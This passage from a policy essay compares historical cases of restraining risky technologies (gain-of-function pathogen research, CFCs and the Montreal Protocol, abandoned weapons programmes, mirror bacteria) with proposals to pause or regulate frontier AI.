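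The ban still depends on case-by-case judgement. An experiment belongs to the banned class only if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences", which, under a footnote, officials must weigh against any contribution to medicines or vaccines. Agencies may fund a second class, "potential" dangerous research, once the independent body is satisfied that the work does not belong to the banned class. Roughly, the banned class covers research with a substantial risk of a bad outcome, and the "potential" class covers research with a smaller but real possibility of one. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) calls the distinction ambiguous. Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter controls for years, said that in practice the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*,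 2026).

The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational work, even to design new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. The White House also acknowledges that stopping privately funded research would require new legislation.

The 2025 suspension continued after the policy was published. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension will end once agencies have issued their guidance and the review body exists. The guidance was due in mid-November. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still listed the policy as a change to watch for and described the flagged research as paused.

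### What defenders and critics say

The main argument for the research is that the same dangerous viruses could arise in nature, where there are no safety precautions. "Nature is the ultimate bioterrorist," said Samuel Stanley, who chaired the biosecurity board when the pause ended. Flu viruses mutate constantly, and two worrying mutations found in separate samples may one day turn up together. Virologists would like to know beforehand whether the combination would spread among people, so that health officials could watch for it and start on vaccines and drugs early.

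Lipsitch answered in 2017 that such experiments had "done almost nothing to improve our preparedness for pandemic". This is a strong reply, because five years had passed since the H5N1 papers and their supporters had stressed early warning more than any other benefit. But it does not rule out a later benefit, and the pause had delayed some of the work that might have produced one.

The case against the research is mainly about accidents. Lipsitch and Ebright both think a pathogen would most likely escape through a laboratory worker who becomes infected without noticing and goes home. "The engineering is not what I'm worried about," Lipsitch said, because accident after accident had resulted from human mistakes. If so, better buildings would remove only part of the risk. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal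 of ASM said the country should instead invest in facilities and training rather than prohibit research on detecting and treating disease. That would steer the research rather than restrain it. Training can reduce human error but not eliminate it, and a single error could be enough to start a pandemic.

Defenders have better evidence for their complaint about a chill on harmless work. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article from *Science*, reports that, by NIH's count, the 2025 order led to the suspension of 40 projects. About half involved tuberculosis, which few experts expect to cause a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Some of the others studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses themselves. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University who had applauded parts of the 2024 policy,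 thinks the new one is meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. She also points out that researchers often can't predict the result of an experiment, which is why they do it. Severe penalties for failing to foresee a result are therefore especially discouraging.

Restrictions have also extended to surveillance. Researchers can search for the next pandemic virus in animals instead of enhancing viruses in a laboratory, although collectors can become infected too. In October 2026 NIH revived a research network on emerging diseases but barred it from hunting for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers objected that the ban conflicted with the programme's mission, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026).

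### Did the pauses lead to better safeguards?

The pauses led to better procedures. By 2024 the rules were clearer and covered more experiments than in 2012, and even Lipsitch thought so. But the pauses produced nothing comparable to the weakened bacteria that followed Asilomar. Neither of the government's two halts required better laboratories or training before it could end. NIH is working on these separately. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, is a draft biosafety policy that would replace the recombinant DNA guidelines and cover all biohazards, but the suspension can end without that policy.

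In 2017 the government ended the three-year pause and let the work resume case by case, although nobody had settled whether the most dangerous experiments were worth their risk. The pause's supporters had hoped it would end with an answer to that question. Even without one, a review can reject the worst proposals. A pause on frontier AI that ended as soon as a regulator adopted a review process could also end with its main question unresolved. The regulator would also need a standard that some systems could fail.

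More time might not have settled the question either, because a good safety record is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten laboratories do this work for ten years, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic. The total risk is then about 1%, whereas a yearly chance of 1 in a million would make it about 0.01%. A decade without such a pandemic is almost certain in both cases, so it hardly helps show which estimate is right. But if a pandemic would kill ten million people, the first estimate implies 100,000 expected deaths and the second 1,000. Scientists could learn from millions of recombinant DNA experiments that a feared harm was not occurring, but for enhanced pandemic viruses they have to rely much more on estimates.

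The 2017 framework was designed to replace the pause with review. Whether this was displacement depends on who is right about the risks, which is unsettled. If Lipsitch is right, review replaced a limit that was still needed, but if Stanley is right, the limit was a harmful mistake. The reassurance effect did not appear among expert critics, who accepted each improvement in the review and kept asking for stricter limits. Broader restraint returned in 2025, though probably more because of the pandemic and a change of government than because of the framework's defects.

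The two strategies helped each other most when officials were deciding what to restrict. Officials exempted almost half of the studies they had stopped in 2014, and in 2025 they suspended tuberculosis projects that few people had worried about. A ban can be narrow only if someone first assesses the experiments in technical detail, and scientists accept a narrow ban more easily.

The 2026 policy may also encourage safer designs, as the NIH rules of 1976 did. A researcher with a borderline project must submit a plan to change the experiment so that it does not produce any of the dangerous outcomes, and the independent body decides whether the changes are sufficient. Nobody knows yet how strict the body will be, or how many researchers will decide that redesigning an experiment is not worth the effort.

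## Ozone chemicals: a phase-out and the search for substitutes

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers once used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans, foams and cleaning solvents because they do not burn, are barely toxic and hardly react with anything. In the two biological cases, scientists or their funders paused experiments, whereas CFCs were already a big business when governments began to limit them. The companies that made CFCs were also the most likely to invent replacements. This makes the case useful for asking whether the limits or the safer alternatives came first.

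### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. A layer of it in the stratosphere, mostly 15 to 35 kilometres up, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, being so unreactive, would drift up to this height intact. Ultraviolet light would then break them apart and free their chlorine, which destroys ozone in two steps:

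Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can therefore destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Bromine, which comes from the halons in some fire extinguishers, has a similar effect.

The damage is worst over Antarctica. Every winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps very cold air there, where clouds form. Chlorine and bromine interact with the cloud particles, enabling rapid ozone loss (NOAA, 2026). The result is the ozone hole, a region of very thin ozone that opens each southern spring.

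In 1974 all this was theory, and nobody knew about the ozone hole. The economist Eugenie Dugoua (2023) recounts in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* that scientists poorly understood the effects of a thinner ozone layer, though it was clear that more ultraviolet light would cause more skin cancer and cataracts.

### From spray cans to a global phase-out

The United States started with the easiest use. A 1977 law led to a ban on CFCs in aerosol sprays in 1978, and DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, removed them from its own sprays to protect its image. Pump sprays were a cheap alternative, so the change cost almost nothing. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed freezing the other uses, but industry resisted and the government dropped the idea.

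In March 1985 countries signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research and monitoring but did not require any cuts. Two months later British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. On 16 September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the first global agreement to limit CFCs, and it took effect in January 1989. They later tightened it several times and extended it to HCFCs and HFCs, which had replaced CFCs.

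| Agreement | Main limits for industrial countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Hold CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, cut them by 20% from 1993 and by 50% from 1998; freeze halons from 1992 |
| London, 1990 | End the use of new CFCs and halons by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End new halons by 1994 and new CFCs by 1996; start limiting HCFCs |
| Kigali, 2016 | Cut HFCs by 85% by 2036 |

Evidence of faster ozone loss sped up the later steps of the phase-out. In October 1991 the UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) found that ozone was disappearing faster than expected. DuPont responded by moving up its deadlines to 1994 for halons and 1996 for CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). Governments adopted the same two dates in Copenhagen a year later. Dugoua calculates that CFC production and consumption fell by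 more than 80% within a decade of the Montreal meeting.

### Why countries joined and complied

Every country benefits from the ozone layer whether or not it gives up CFCs, so each has a reason to let the others bear the cost. Production can also move to countries that stay outside an agreement. The protocol dealt with both problems by restricting trade. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members or buy products containing CFCs from them, and they threatened to extend the ban to goods made with CFCs. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers, and would lose more as other countries joined. Dugoua argues that these measures made the agreement economically binding, so companies could believe it would last.

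Poorer countries needed a different incentive to join, because they had done little to cause the problem and wanted refrigerators. The protocol gave countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a ten-year grace period, and in London the members created a fund to pay the extra costs of switching. China and India joined only after that. In November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, members agreed on $695 million for the fund for the next three years, almost half of it left over from earlier rounds.

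Exemptions stopped a few hard cases from delaying the whole ban. Makers of asthma inhalers, for example, could keep using CFCs until they had a safe replacement. The protocol also provides for expert reviews at least every four years. After a review, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, and the change binds all members without a new round of ratification.

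The ozone negotiators started with weak limits that they could easily tighten, whereas the scientists at Asilomar started with strict rules that they expected to relax. Starting with weak limits suited a harm that builds up slowly, because weak limits in the early years did not lead to disaster.

### DuPont's research and the threat of regulation

DuPont began looking for alternatives in the mid-1970s, soon after the first warning. The *DuPont Position Statement on the Chlorofluorocarbon/Ozone/Greenhouse Issues* (1986) reports that by 1980 the company had found several environmentally acceptable compounds with the right physical properties for some, but not all, uses of CFCs.

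Then the prospect of regulation faded. Greenpeace, which was campaigning against DuPont, alleges in its case study *Du Pont* that the company suspended the research once Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, because it no longer expected political pressure. The study also reports that DuPont had set up an industry lobby group in 1980, which was still arguing in 1986 that the science was too uncertain to justify action. Even without bad faith, a company had little reason to spend money developing a substitute that cost more than CFCs, because hardly anyone would buy it while CFCs remained legal.

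In March 1988, six months after the Montreal meeting, scientists attributed the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs. DuPont announced that month that it would phase out CFC production, according to a business-school case (INSEAD, 2026). In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, company official Glas gave the turn of the century as the target and urged all countries to ratify the protocol quickly. The protocol then required only a 50% cut.

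DuPont did not yet have replacements ready to sell. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported in March 1988 that the leading candidates faced at least five more years of safety tests. One promising substitute for a solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. Research then sped up. According to *Still developing environmentally safer refrigerants*, in the trade paper ACHR News, DuPont's researchers had filed 20 patents for HFC refrigerants by the end of 1989, and the company launched its first products in 1991.

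DuPont also had a commercial reason to change sides. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that CFCs were becoming less profitable and promising alternatives already existed, so international regulation offered DuPont and a few other producers a new and more profitable market. An American law alone would have left foreign rivals free to sell the cheaper CFCs. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes chemical companies that first opposed a treaty, then supported it, and then competed to sell the replacements.

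This evidence suggests that some steering came before the treaty and helped make it acceptable. Without its research in the 1970s, DuPont would have had much less reason to think it could profit from a ban. But the company began that research in response to a warning that might lead to regulation, and the costly work of turning known compounds into products came after 1987.

### What patents show about the order of events

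Dugoua tested this order across the whole industry. Some commentators say that countries agreed to the protocol because substitutes were readily available before the negotiations. If so, the protocol should have had little effect on research. Dugoua took 14 molecules that scientists and industry experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs, and counted how many American patents and scientific articles mentioned them each year.

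Dugoua compared the 14 molecules with a group of hazardous air pollutants that have similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone, because a rise after 1987 could simply mean that chemists were publishing more about everything. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the second group's change after 1987 from the first group's. It assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the protocol. To make this assumption more plausible, Dugoua used software to sort patents and articles by subject and adjusted for each molecule's scientific and industrial context.

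Before 1987 there were few patents or articles on the substitutes, and the numbers were not rising. Afterwards patents rose by about 400% and articles by about 500%. The increases became statistically significant in 1989 for patents and 1990 for articles, which fits the time it takes to turn research into a patent application or a paper. Dugoua also tried a method that constructs an artificial comparison molecule from a weighted mix of real ones, and it gave much smaller increases, about 135% for patents and 180% for articles. The direction of the effect is therefore clearer than its size, but even the lower estimate means that patenting more than doubled.

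Dugoua found that patents rose gradually after countries signed the treaty. If companies had made their discoveries earlier and kept them secret until the treaty created a market, there should have been a burst of patents right after the signing, as companies hurried to protect what they already had. Patents also rose about as much for molecules that companies did not use in consumer appliances, which suggests that worried shoppers did not drive the research.

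The study is less able to separate the protocol's effect from that of later events. By 1989, when the rise in patents became significant, scientists had linked the ozone hole to CFCs, DuPont had promised to stop making them, and stricter limits looked likely. Some of the research may have been a response to the expected ban rather than to the 50% cut agreed in 1987. This matters for judging the protocol, but much less for the question of steering and restraint, because an expected ban is also a form of restraint.

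The two accounts of the substitutes also differ less than they seem to. Chemists had known the molecules on paper for decades, so in one sense the substitutes existed. But chemists did not yet know enough about the compounds' toxicity or how they behaved when heated and compressed, and engineers still had to adapt equipment to them. Some uses were easy to change. Companies could recycle CFCs or use them more efficiently, and in 1988 American regulators approved an HCFC for fast-food packaging, but refrigeration and air conditioning were much harder to change.

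This mixture of easy and hard cuts helps explain why the treaty became stricter. In an invented example, a country can eliminate half of its CFC use for $1 a kilogram and the rest for $20, and its government will accept a cost of up to $5. The government can sign a treaty for a 50% cut but not for a ban. If companies then develop a refrigerant that lowers the $20 cost to $4, the same government can accept a ban at the next meeting. Companies will do this research only if they expect the limit to tighten, or expect CFCs to become scarce and expensive as demand for cooling grows. Standard economic theory predicts that countries sign environmental treaties only when compliance is cheap. Dugoua argues that they sign when they *expect* it to be cheap, and that the research that follows a modest but binding agreement can make a stricter one possible.

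The aerosol ban did not have this effect, and patents on the 14 substitutes stayed flat for years after it. Manufacturers could comply by fitting a pump, so they had no need to invent a new chemical. Restraint encouraged research only when it threatened uses for which there was no easy substitute.

### Replacements with faults of their own

HCFCs were among the first replacements. They contain hydrogen, which makes most of the gas break down before it reaches the stratosphere. But they also contain chlorine, so they still destroy some ozone, and the treaty's members began to limit them in 1992. HFCs contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Their use grew as CFCs and HCFCs disappeared and more people bought air conditioners. By 2016 it was rising by 10–15% a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

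In October 2016 the members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs as well, though these gases do not harm the ozone layer, which the treaty was written to protect. Industrial countries began in 2019 and most developing countries in 2024. A last group will start in 2028 and has a deadline of 2047. By October 2026, 175 of the protocol's 198 members had ratified the amendment. The Ozone Secretariat reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year. It projects that emissions would have almost tripled between 2020 and 2050 without the amendment, and it expects the cuts to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

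Limits on HFCs came 29 years after the Montreal meeting. Companies had developed chemicals that met the treaty's ozone requirements, but had no comparable reason to avoid warming the climate. This is a general weakness of steering technology with rules, since designers focus on the harm that a rule penalises. The phase-out was still well worth it, because CFCs harm both the ozone layer and the climate. When the replacements became a problem, the treaty's members already had a fund, staggered deadlines and annual meetings.

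### Secret production and leaks

The ban has been harder to enforce than its reputation suggests. Countries were supposed to have stopped almost all production of CFC-11, once widely used to make foam, by 2010. But in 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, which pointed to unreported production. Scientists used measurements in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions dropped sharply by 2019, after Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers.

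Scientists caught the violation only after several years, by measuring the air, because countries' own reports had not revealed it. A similar gap now exists for HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, because the atmosphere contains more of it than countries' reports can explain. The Ozone Secretariat reports that members, at their meeting in November 2026, encouraged one another to share measurements voluntarily and asked for more analysis. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on stronger measures against illegal trade.

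Other emissions are legal because the protocol does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up as ingredients, or feedstocks, in making other chemicals. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) reports that the negotiators assumed only 0.5% of this material would escape. Actual emissions have been higher. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to ten years.

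### How far the ozone layer has recovered

The latest full assessment by WMO and the UN Environment Programme, published in 2022, predicted that under current policies ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next assessment is due at the end of 2026. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 to their level before the hole appeared. Recovery is slow because CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere.

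The ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of long-term progress. The 2025 hole was one of the least severe in more than two decades, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area in 48 years of monitoring, at an average of 9.6 million square miles. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex and still considers the recovery on track. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 levels.

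### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

CFCs were a mature product. Negotiators could list the molecules they wanted to limit, and a CFC made in 1996 was the same as one made in 1986. Frontier AI changes every few months, so the parties to an AI treaty would have to keep redefining what it limits.

The harm from CFCs was also measurable. Although governments signed the protocol six months before scientists attributed the ozone hole to CFCs, they already knew the hole existed, and the later, stricter limits followed better measurements. There is no comparable measurement for an AI catastrophe, and one may not be available until it is too late. The damage from CFCs was also gradual, so even a 50% cut did some good. Halving the number of dangerous AI systems would protect people much less if, as with Bostrom's self-copying machines, a single escape could be fatal.

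The CFC and AI industries both have few leading companies, which makes negotiation easier. Trade limits might also work for AI, since the most advanced chips come from a few suppliers. Violations would be harder to detect. Scientists can measure gas from a secret CFC factory in another country, but a training run leaves no such trace, so an AI agreement would need other methods of verification.

The biggest difference between CFCs and AI is in the substitutes. A new refrigerant kept food just as cold, so DuPont could give up CFCs and keep its customers, and a chemist could confirm that the substitute contained no chlorine. AI companies sell capability, which is also what makes their systems potentially dangerous, so a weaker system would be a poor replacement. A well-aligned system of equal ability would be a good replacement, but nobody has a test for alignment as reliable as a chemical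 analysis.

The design of a restriction would therefore affect how much alignment research it encouraged. The ozone treaty banned certain chemicals and left companies free to sell refrigerators, so whoever found a safer chemical won the market. A halt on all advanced AI would be more like a ban on refrigeration. It might give researchers more time, but companies would have a commercial reason to pay for safety work only if they expected to be allowed to sell a system proven safe.

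## What larger collections of cases show

Recombinant DNA, gain-of-function research and ozone chemicals are well known partly because people restrained them. These cases help explain how steering and restraint interact, but not how often restraint succeeds, so several researchers have compiled longer lists. The lists are better evidence about whether restraint is possible than about how it relates to steering, because the researchers did not systematically record whether safety work came before restraint.

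### Delayed and abandoned technologies

Maas's survey in Verfassungsblog covers more than twenty technologies. Some merely arrived late. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. People gave up other technologies on purpose. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon, and a Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Governments also considered or began roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

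Maas argues that such a list is probably too short, because two biases make restraint look rarer than it was. People remember new weapons and broken treaties, but machines that nobody built are barely recorded, if at all. Later observers may also assume that an abandoned project could never have worked, even if the people who stopped it thought it could.

But most of the examples are not clear cases of people limiting a technology because it was dangerous. Maas acknowledges that many projects ended because they seemed too expensive, unworkable or redundant, or because officials were fighting each other. Worries about risk, treaties or public opinion appear to have been decisive in only a few. Maas also thinks AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past, such as a long development period with nothing to sell.

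### Resisted temptations

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, used a narrower definition. It looked for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of possible harm to others, which excludes projects that ended only because they cost too much. The cases are not a random sample, because staff found candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, and then chose promising ones to investigate.

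The researcher Jeffrey Heninger completed three case studies:

- geoengineering, here meaning the release of reflective particles high in the atmosphere to cool the planet
- nuclear power
- human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could bring $1–10 trillion a year in benefits at a cost of $1–10 billion. Challenge trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month.

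The project's biggest weakness, as AI Impacts admits, is that it is unclear who could have collected these benefits. A cooler planet benefits everyone, and a company that paid for the particles could not have charged everyone who benefited. If nobody stood to gain much personally, the incentive to proceed was weaker than the totals suggest. AI companies can charge for their systems, so they have a stronger incentive to continue.

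In the United States, an attempt to steer nuclear power ended up restraining it. Regulators demanded safer reactors rather than banning them, and AI Impacts estimates that the rules made plants ten times as expensive to build. Until about 1970, each doubling of total nuclear capacity had cut the cost of a new plant by a constant fraction. The restraint then slowed steering, because when companies built fewer plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. Geoengineering has a similar problem. Its opponents object that nobody has shown it to be safe, and they also oppose the small experiments that would help to find out.

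Social norms were powerful in all three cases, and scientists had the most influence while a technology was young. Their influence can promote a technology as well as restrain it. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger uses these cases to argue that a long halt to AI would not need a global police state. Under ordinary laws and regulators, American companies began building almost no new nuclear reactors for decades after 1978, while the rest of the economy kept growing. Innovation tends to cluster in a few places, and Heninger argues that when regulation crushes a cluster, it does not usually move to another country. Most of this evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years, so we can learn little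 from it about a permanent ban, or about a technology that gives a country a decisive military advantage.

### Protest

Public protest contributed to some of these decisions. In 2021 Harvard researchers planned to test geoengineering equipment over northern Sweden without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and several environmental groups objected in an open letter, and about a month later the project's advisory committee put the test on hold. In Soviet Kazakhstan, a movement led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests scheduled for 1989. European governments had stopped approving new genetically modified crops by 1999, after only a few years of protest and despite heavy lobbying by biotechnology companies.

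The protesters' influence is hard to measure because we have to guess what would have happened without them. The timing makes it fairly clear in the Harvard case, but less so in Germany. In 2010 the German government extended the life of the country's nuclear plants, which was expected to bring energy companies about €73 billion in extra profit, and in 2011 it reversed the decision. The reversal followed both mass demonstrations and the Fukushima accident in Japan. Campaigns against CFCs and fossil fuels also coincided with other pressures, including new scientific evidence and, for CFCs, the prospect of profitable replacements.

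These cases show that protesters can help defeat a profitable industry, at least in one region. The Harvard test is a weaker precedent for AI because a university has much less money at stake in an experiment than an AI company has in its next model.

### Does progress jump after a pause?

A common objection to pausing AI is that progress might jump when the pause ends. Suppose governments banned all progress in AI capabilities for five years while chip makers kept improving their products. Once the ban ended, developers could immediately train much larger systems. This stored-up potential is called an overhang. Safety researchers would have less time to study each new generation than if progress had been steady.

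The size of the jump would depend on how fast chips improved during the ban. In an example with invented numbers, if computing power per dollar doubled every two years, the same budget would buy 5.7 times as much computing power after five years. But AI companies buy a large share of advanced chips, so a ban would reduce demand, which could slow improvement. If doubling took four years instead, the budget would buy only 2.4 times as much.

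AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* tested the objection against history. It examined several hundred graphs from two sources. One was the Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, most of them recording a technology's average cost and production over time. The other was a set of 21 case studies from the group's own work on sudden technological progress. To count as an example of overhang, a technology had to show a clear trend, then a pause, then fast growth back to the old trend. The pause also had to have an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and the later growth had to come from better inputs.

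They found no good example. The nearest was the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939 because of the Second World War. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and the record rose very rapidly for the next two years but never quite returned to its old trend.

Optical cables matched the expected graph more closely, but their pause came from the technology itself, because engineers had to make three design changes at once before the next generation of cables would work. The researchers also considered Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, because the government later reversed it. They could not find comparable prices from before and after the ban, but people drank less after it than before, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly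 become much cheaper.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely; the recombinant DNA pause, for instance, ended in new rules. Investors and skilled workers leave a field they expect to remain restricted, and the makers of its inputs lose customers.

This is good evidence that overhangs are uncommon, but weaker evidence that AI would not have one. Few of the technologies were paused by outside forces while their main input kept improving, so only a handful of the hundreds of graphs really tested the idea. In the closest test, progress did jump. A reader of the article also noted that most technologies advance mainly through research on the technology itself, whereas AI may depend more on computing power, which keeps getting cheaper. Regulators could reduce the danger of a sudden jump by raising a limit in stages instead of removing it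 all at once.

### Mirror bacteria

Scientists have tried to stop one technology, mirror bacteria, before anyone could build it. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life makes its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have both reversed.

Some researchers wanted to make such an organism out of curiosity and for possible uses in medicine. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, together worth nearly $4 million, towards designing and building mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

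In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to create mirror bacteria, argued against doing so in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They explained that immune systems rely on the shape of molecules and might largely fail to respond to bacteria whose molecules are reversed. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria. In the worst case, mirror bacteria might spread through many ecosystems and cause widespread deadly infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of the 38 scientists had at first doubted that the danger was serious.

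They also considered weakening the bacteria, as researchers had done for recombinant DNA, but rejected the idea. A weakened strain might evolve or escape through human error, and someone else could fairly easily remove its safeguards. The signatories concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, even weakened ones, without compelling evidence that the danger was not extraordinary.

The proposed restraint is narrow. Scientists would not build a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, but they could still make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs. Making these molecules doesn't require mirror bacteria, so researchers would give up little.

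Since then, governments and advisers have begun to respond to the warning. The American funding ban of July 2026 covers the creation of mirror bacteria. The same month, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) recommended in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that the United States commit to never developing mirror life and work with China to prevent it. They argue that prevention has to come before the first organism exists, because the organism may be impossible to contain afterwards.

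Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that no group is known to be working on a mirror organism. But Kalra and colleagues report that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell. Progress in neighbouring fields is also making this easier. Ireland quotes the United Nations' scientific advisory board, which found in March 2026 that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts, including enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. In November, Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) estimated in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that mirror life could be 10 to 30 years away.

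Mirror bacteria are a clear example of scientists choosing restraint because they thought steering would fail. But this restraint has not yet been seriously tested, since nobody can make mirror bacteria and renouncing them is therefore easy. Restraint will be harder to maintain if mirror life becomes cheap to create, or if a government decides it would make a useful weapon. Frontier AI is already past the early stage at which the biologists acted.

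### Problems with learning from lists

Maas and AI Impacts looked for cases of restraint, so they were almost certain to find some. A collection of successes shows that restraint can happen, but without failures for comparison, we can't tell which conditions made the difference. If most successful bans involved only a few producers, for example, we would still need to know how many failed bans also involved only a few.

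Nobody has a good count of the dangerous technologies that went unrestrained, either. Thirty cases of restraint would be half of 60 dangerous technologies but only 1% of 3,000. Heninger notes that "Most technologies are not banned", but most are not frightening either. The rate of restraint therefore depends on which technologies count as dangerous, and people may judge a technology more dangerous because somebody tried to ban it.

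Nuclear weapons programmes are easier to count. AI Impacts counts about ten states with nuclear weapons, so roughly 70% of the programmes in Maas's estimate did not lead to a lasting arsenal. However, some of these programmes were only proposals, and the reasons for ending them were mixed. Sweden formally gave up its programme in 1968, partly because public opposition had grown, but also because the government thought a small arsenal would be expensive and deter few attacks. Treating every abandoned programme as an act of caution would exaggerate how often fear of a technology is enough to stop it.

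### Nuclear weapons and frontier AI

Each of these countries also made its decision while others kept their bombs, so the record is more encouraging about limiting the number of nuclear powers than about persuading the leading ones to stop. Limiting numbers may not be enough for AI. AI Impacts points out that two nuclear power plants are about twice as risky as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger the whole world.

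*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has many civilian uses, that private companies build it, that it is hard to detect and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because failed nuclear policies serve as warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, seeing it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to attack and wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

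Nuclear history also shows one difficulty in steering a technology that rivals are developing. Hatz describes research on American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Complex safety measures were harder to share than simple ones because they required close technical cooperation, which could expose secrets. Rival AI developers might hesitate to share advanced safety methods for the same reason.

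The table compares frontier AI with four other technologies. AI is hard to verify partly because inspectors may struggle to tell a data centre training an AI system from one updating a search engine.

| | Profit | Developers | Ease of verification | Substitutes | Visible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (1974) | None yet | A limited number of laboratories | Moderate, mainly through funders | Weakened bacteria for many experiments | None |
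| Gain-of-function research | Little | A few specialised laboratories | Hard, because people dispute which experiments count | Safer methods for some questions | Laboratory accidents, but no pandemic firmly traced to it |
| Ozone chemicals | Large, but declining for CFCs | A few big producers | Fairly easy, though tracing secret production took years | Good for most uses, after more research | A measured ozone hole |
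| Nuclear weapons | Little commercial profit, great military value | About ten states | Moderate, because bombs need rare materials and large plants | An ally's protection, for some states | Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| Frontier AI | Large | A few leading companies | Hard, though large data centres are visible | None of equal ability and proven safety | Smaller incidents, no catastrophe |

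## Models of races: when safer technology leads developers to take more risk

Historical cases seldom show what competitors would have done with a safer technology. Formal models can, but only by simplifying the competitors. A modeller specifies what each developer wants and can do, then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. Several models of AI races examine when risk compensation occurs and how much of a safety gain it offsets.

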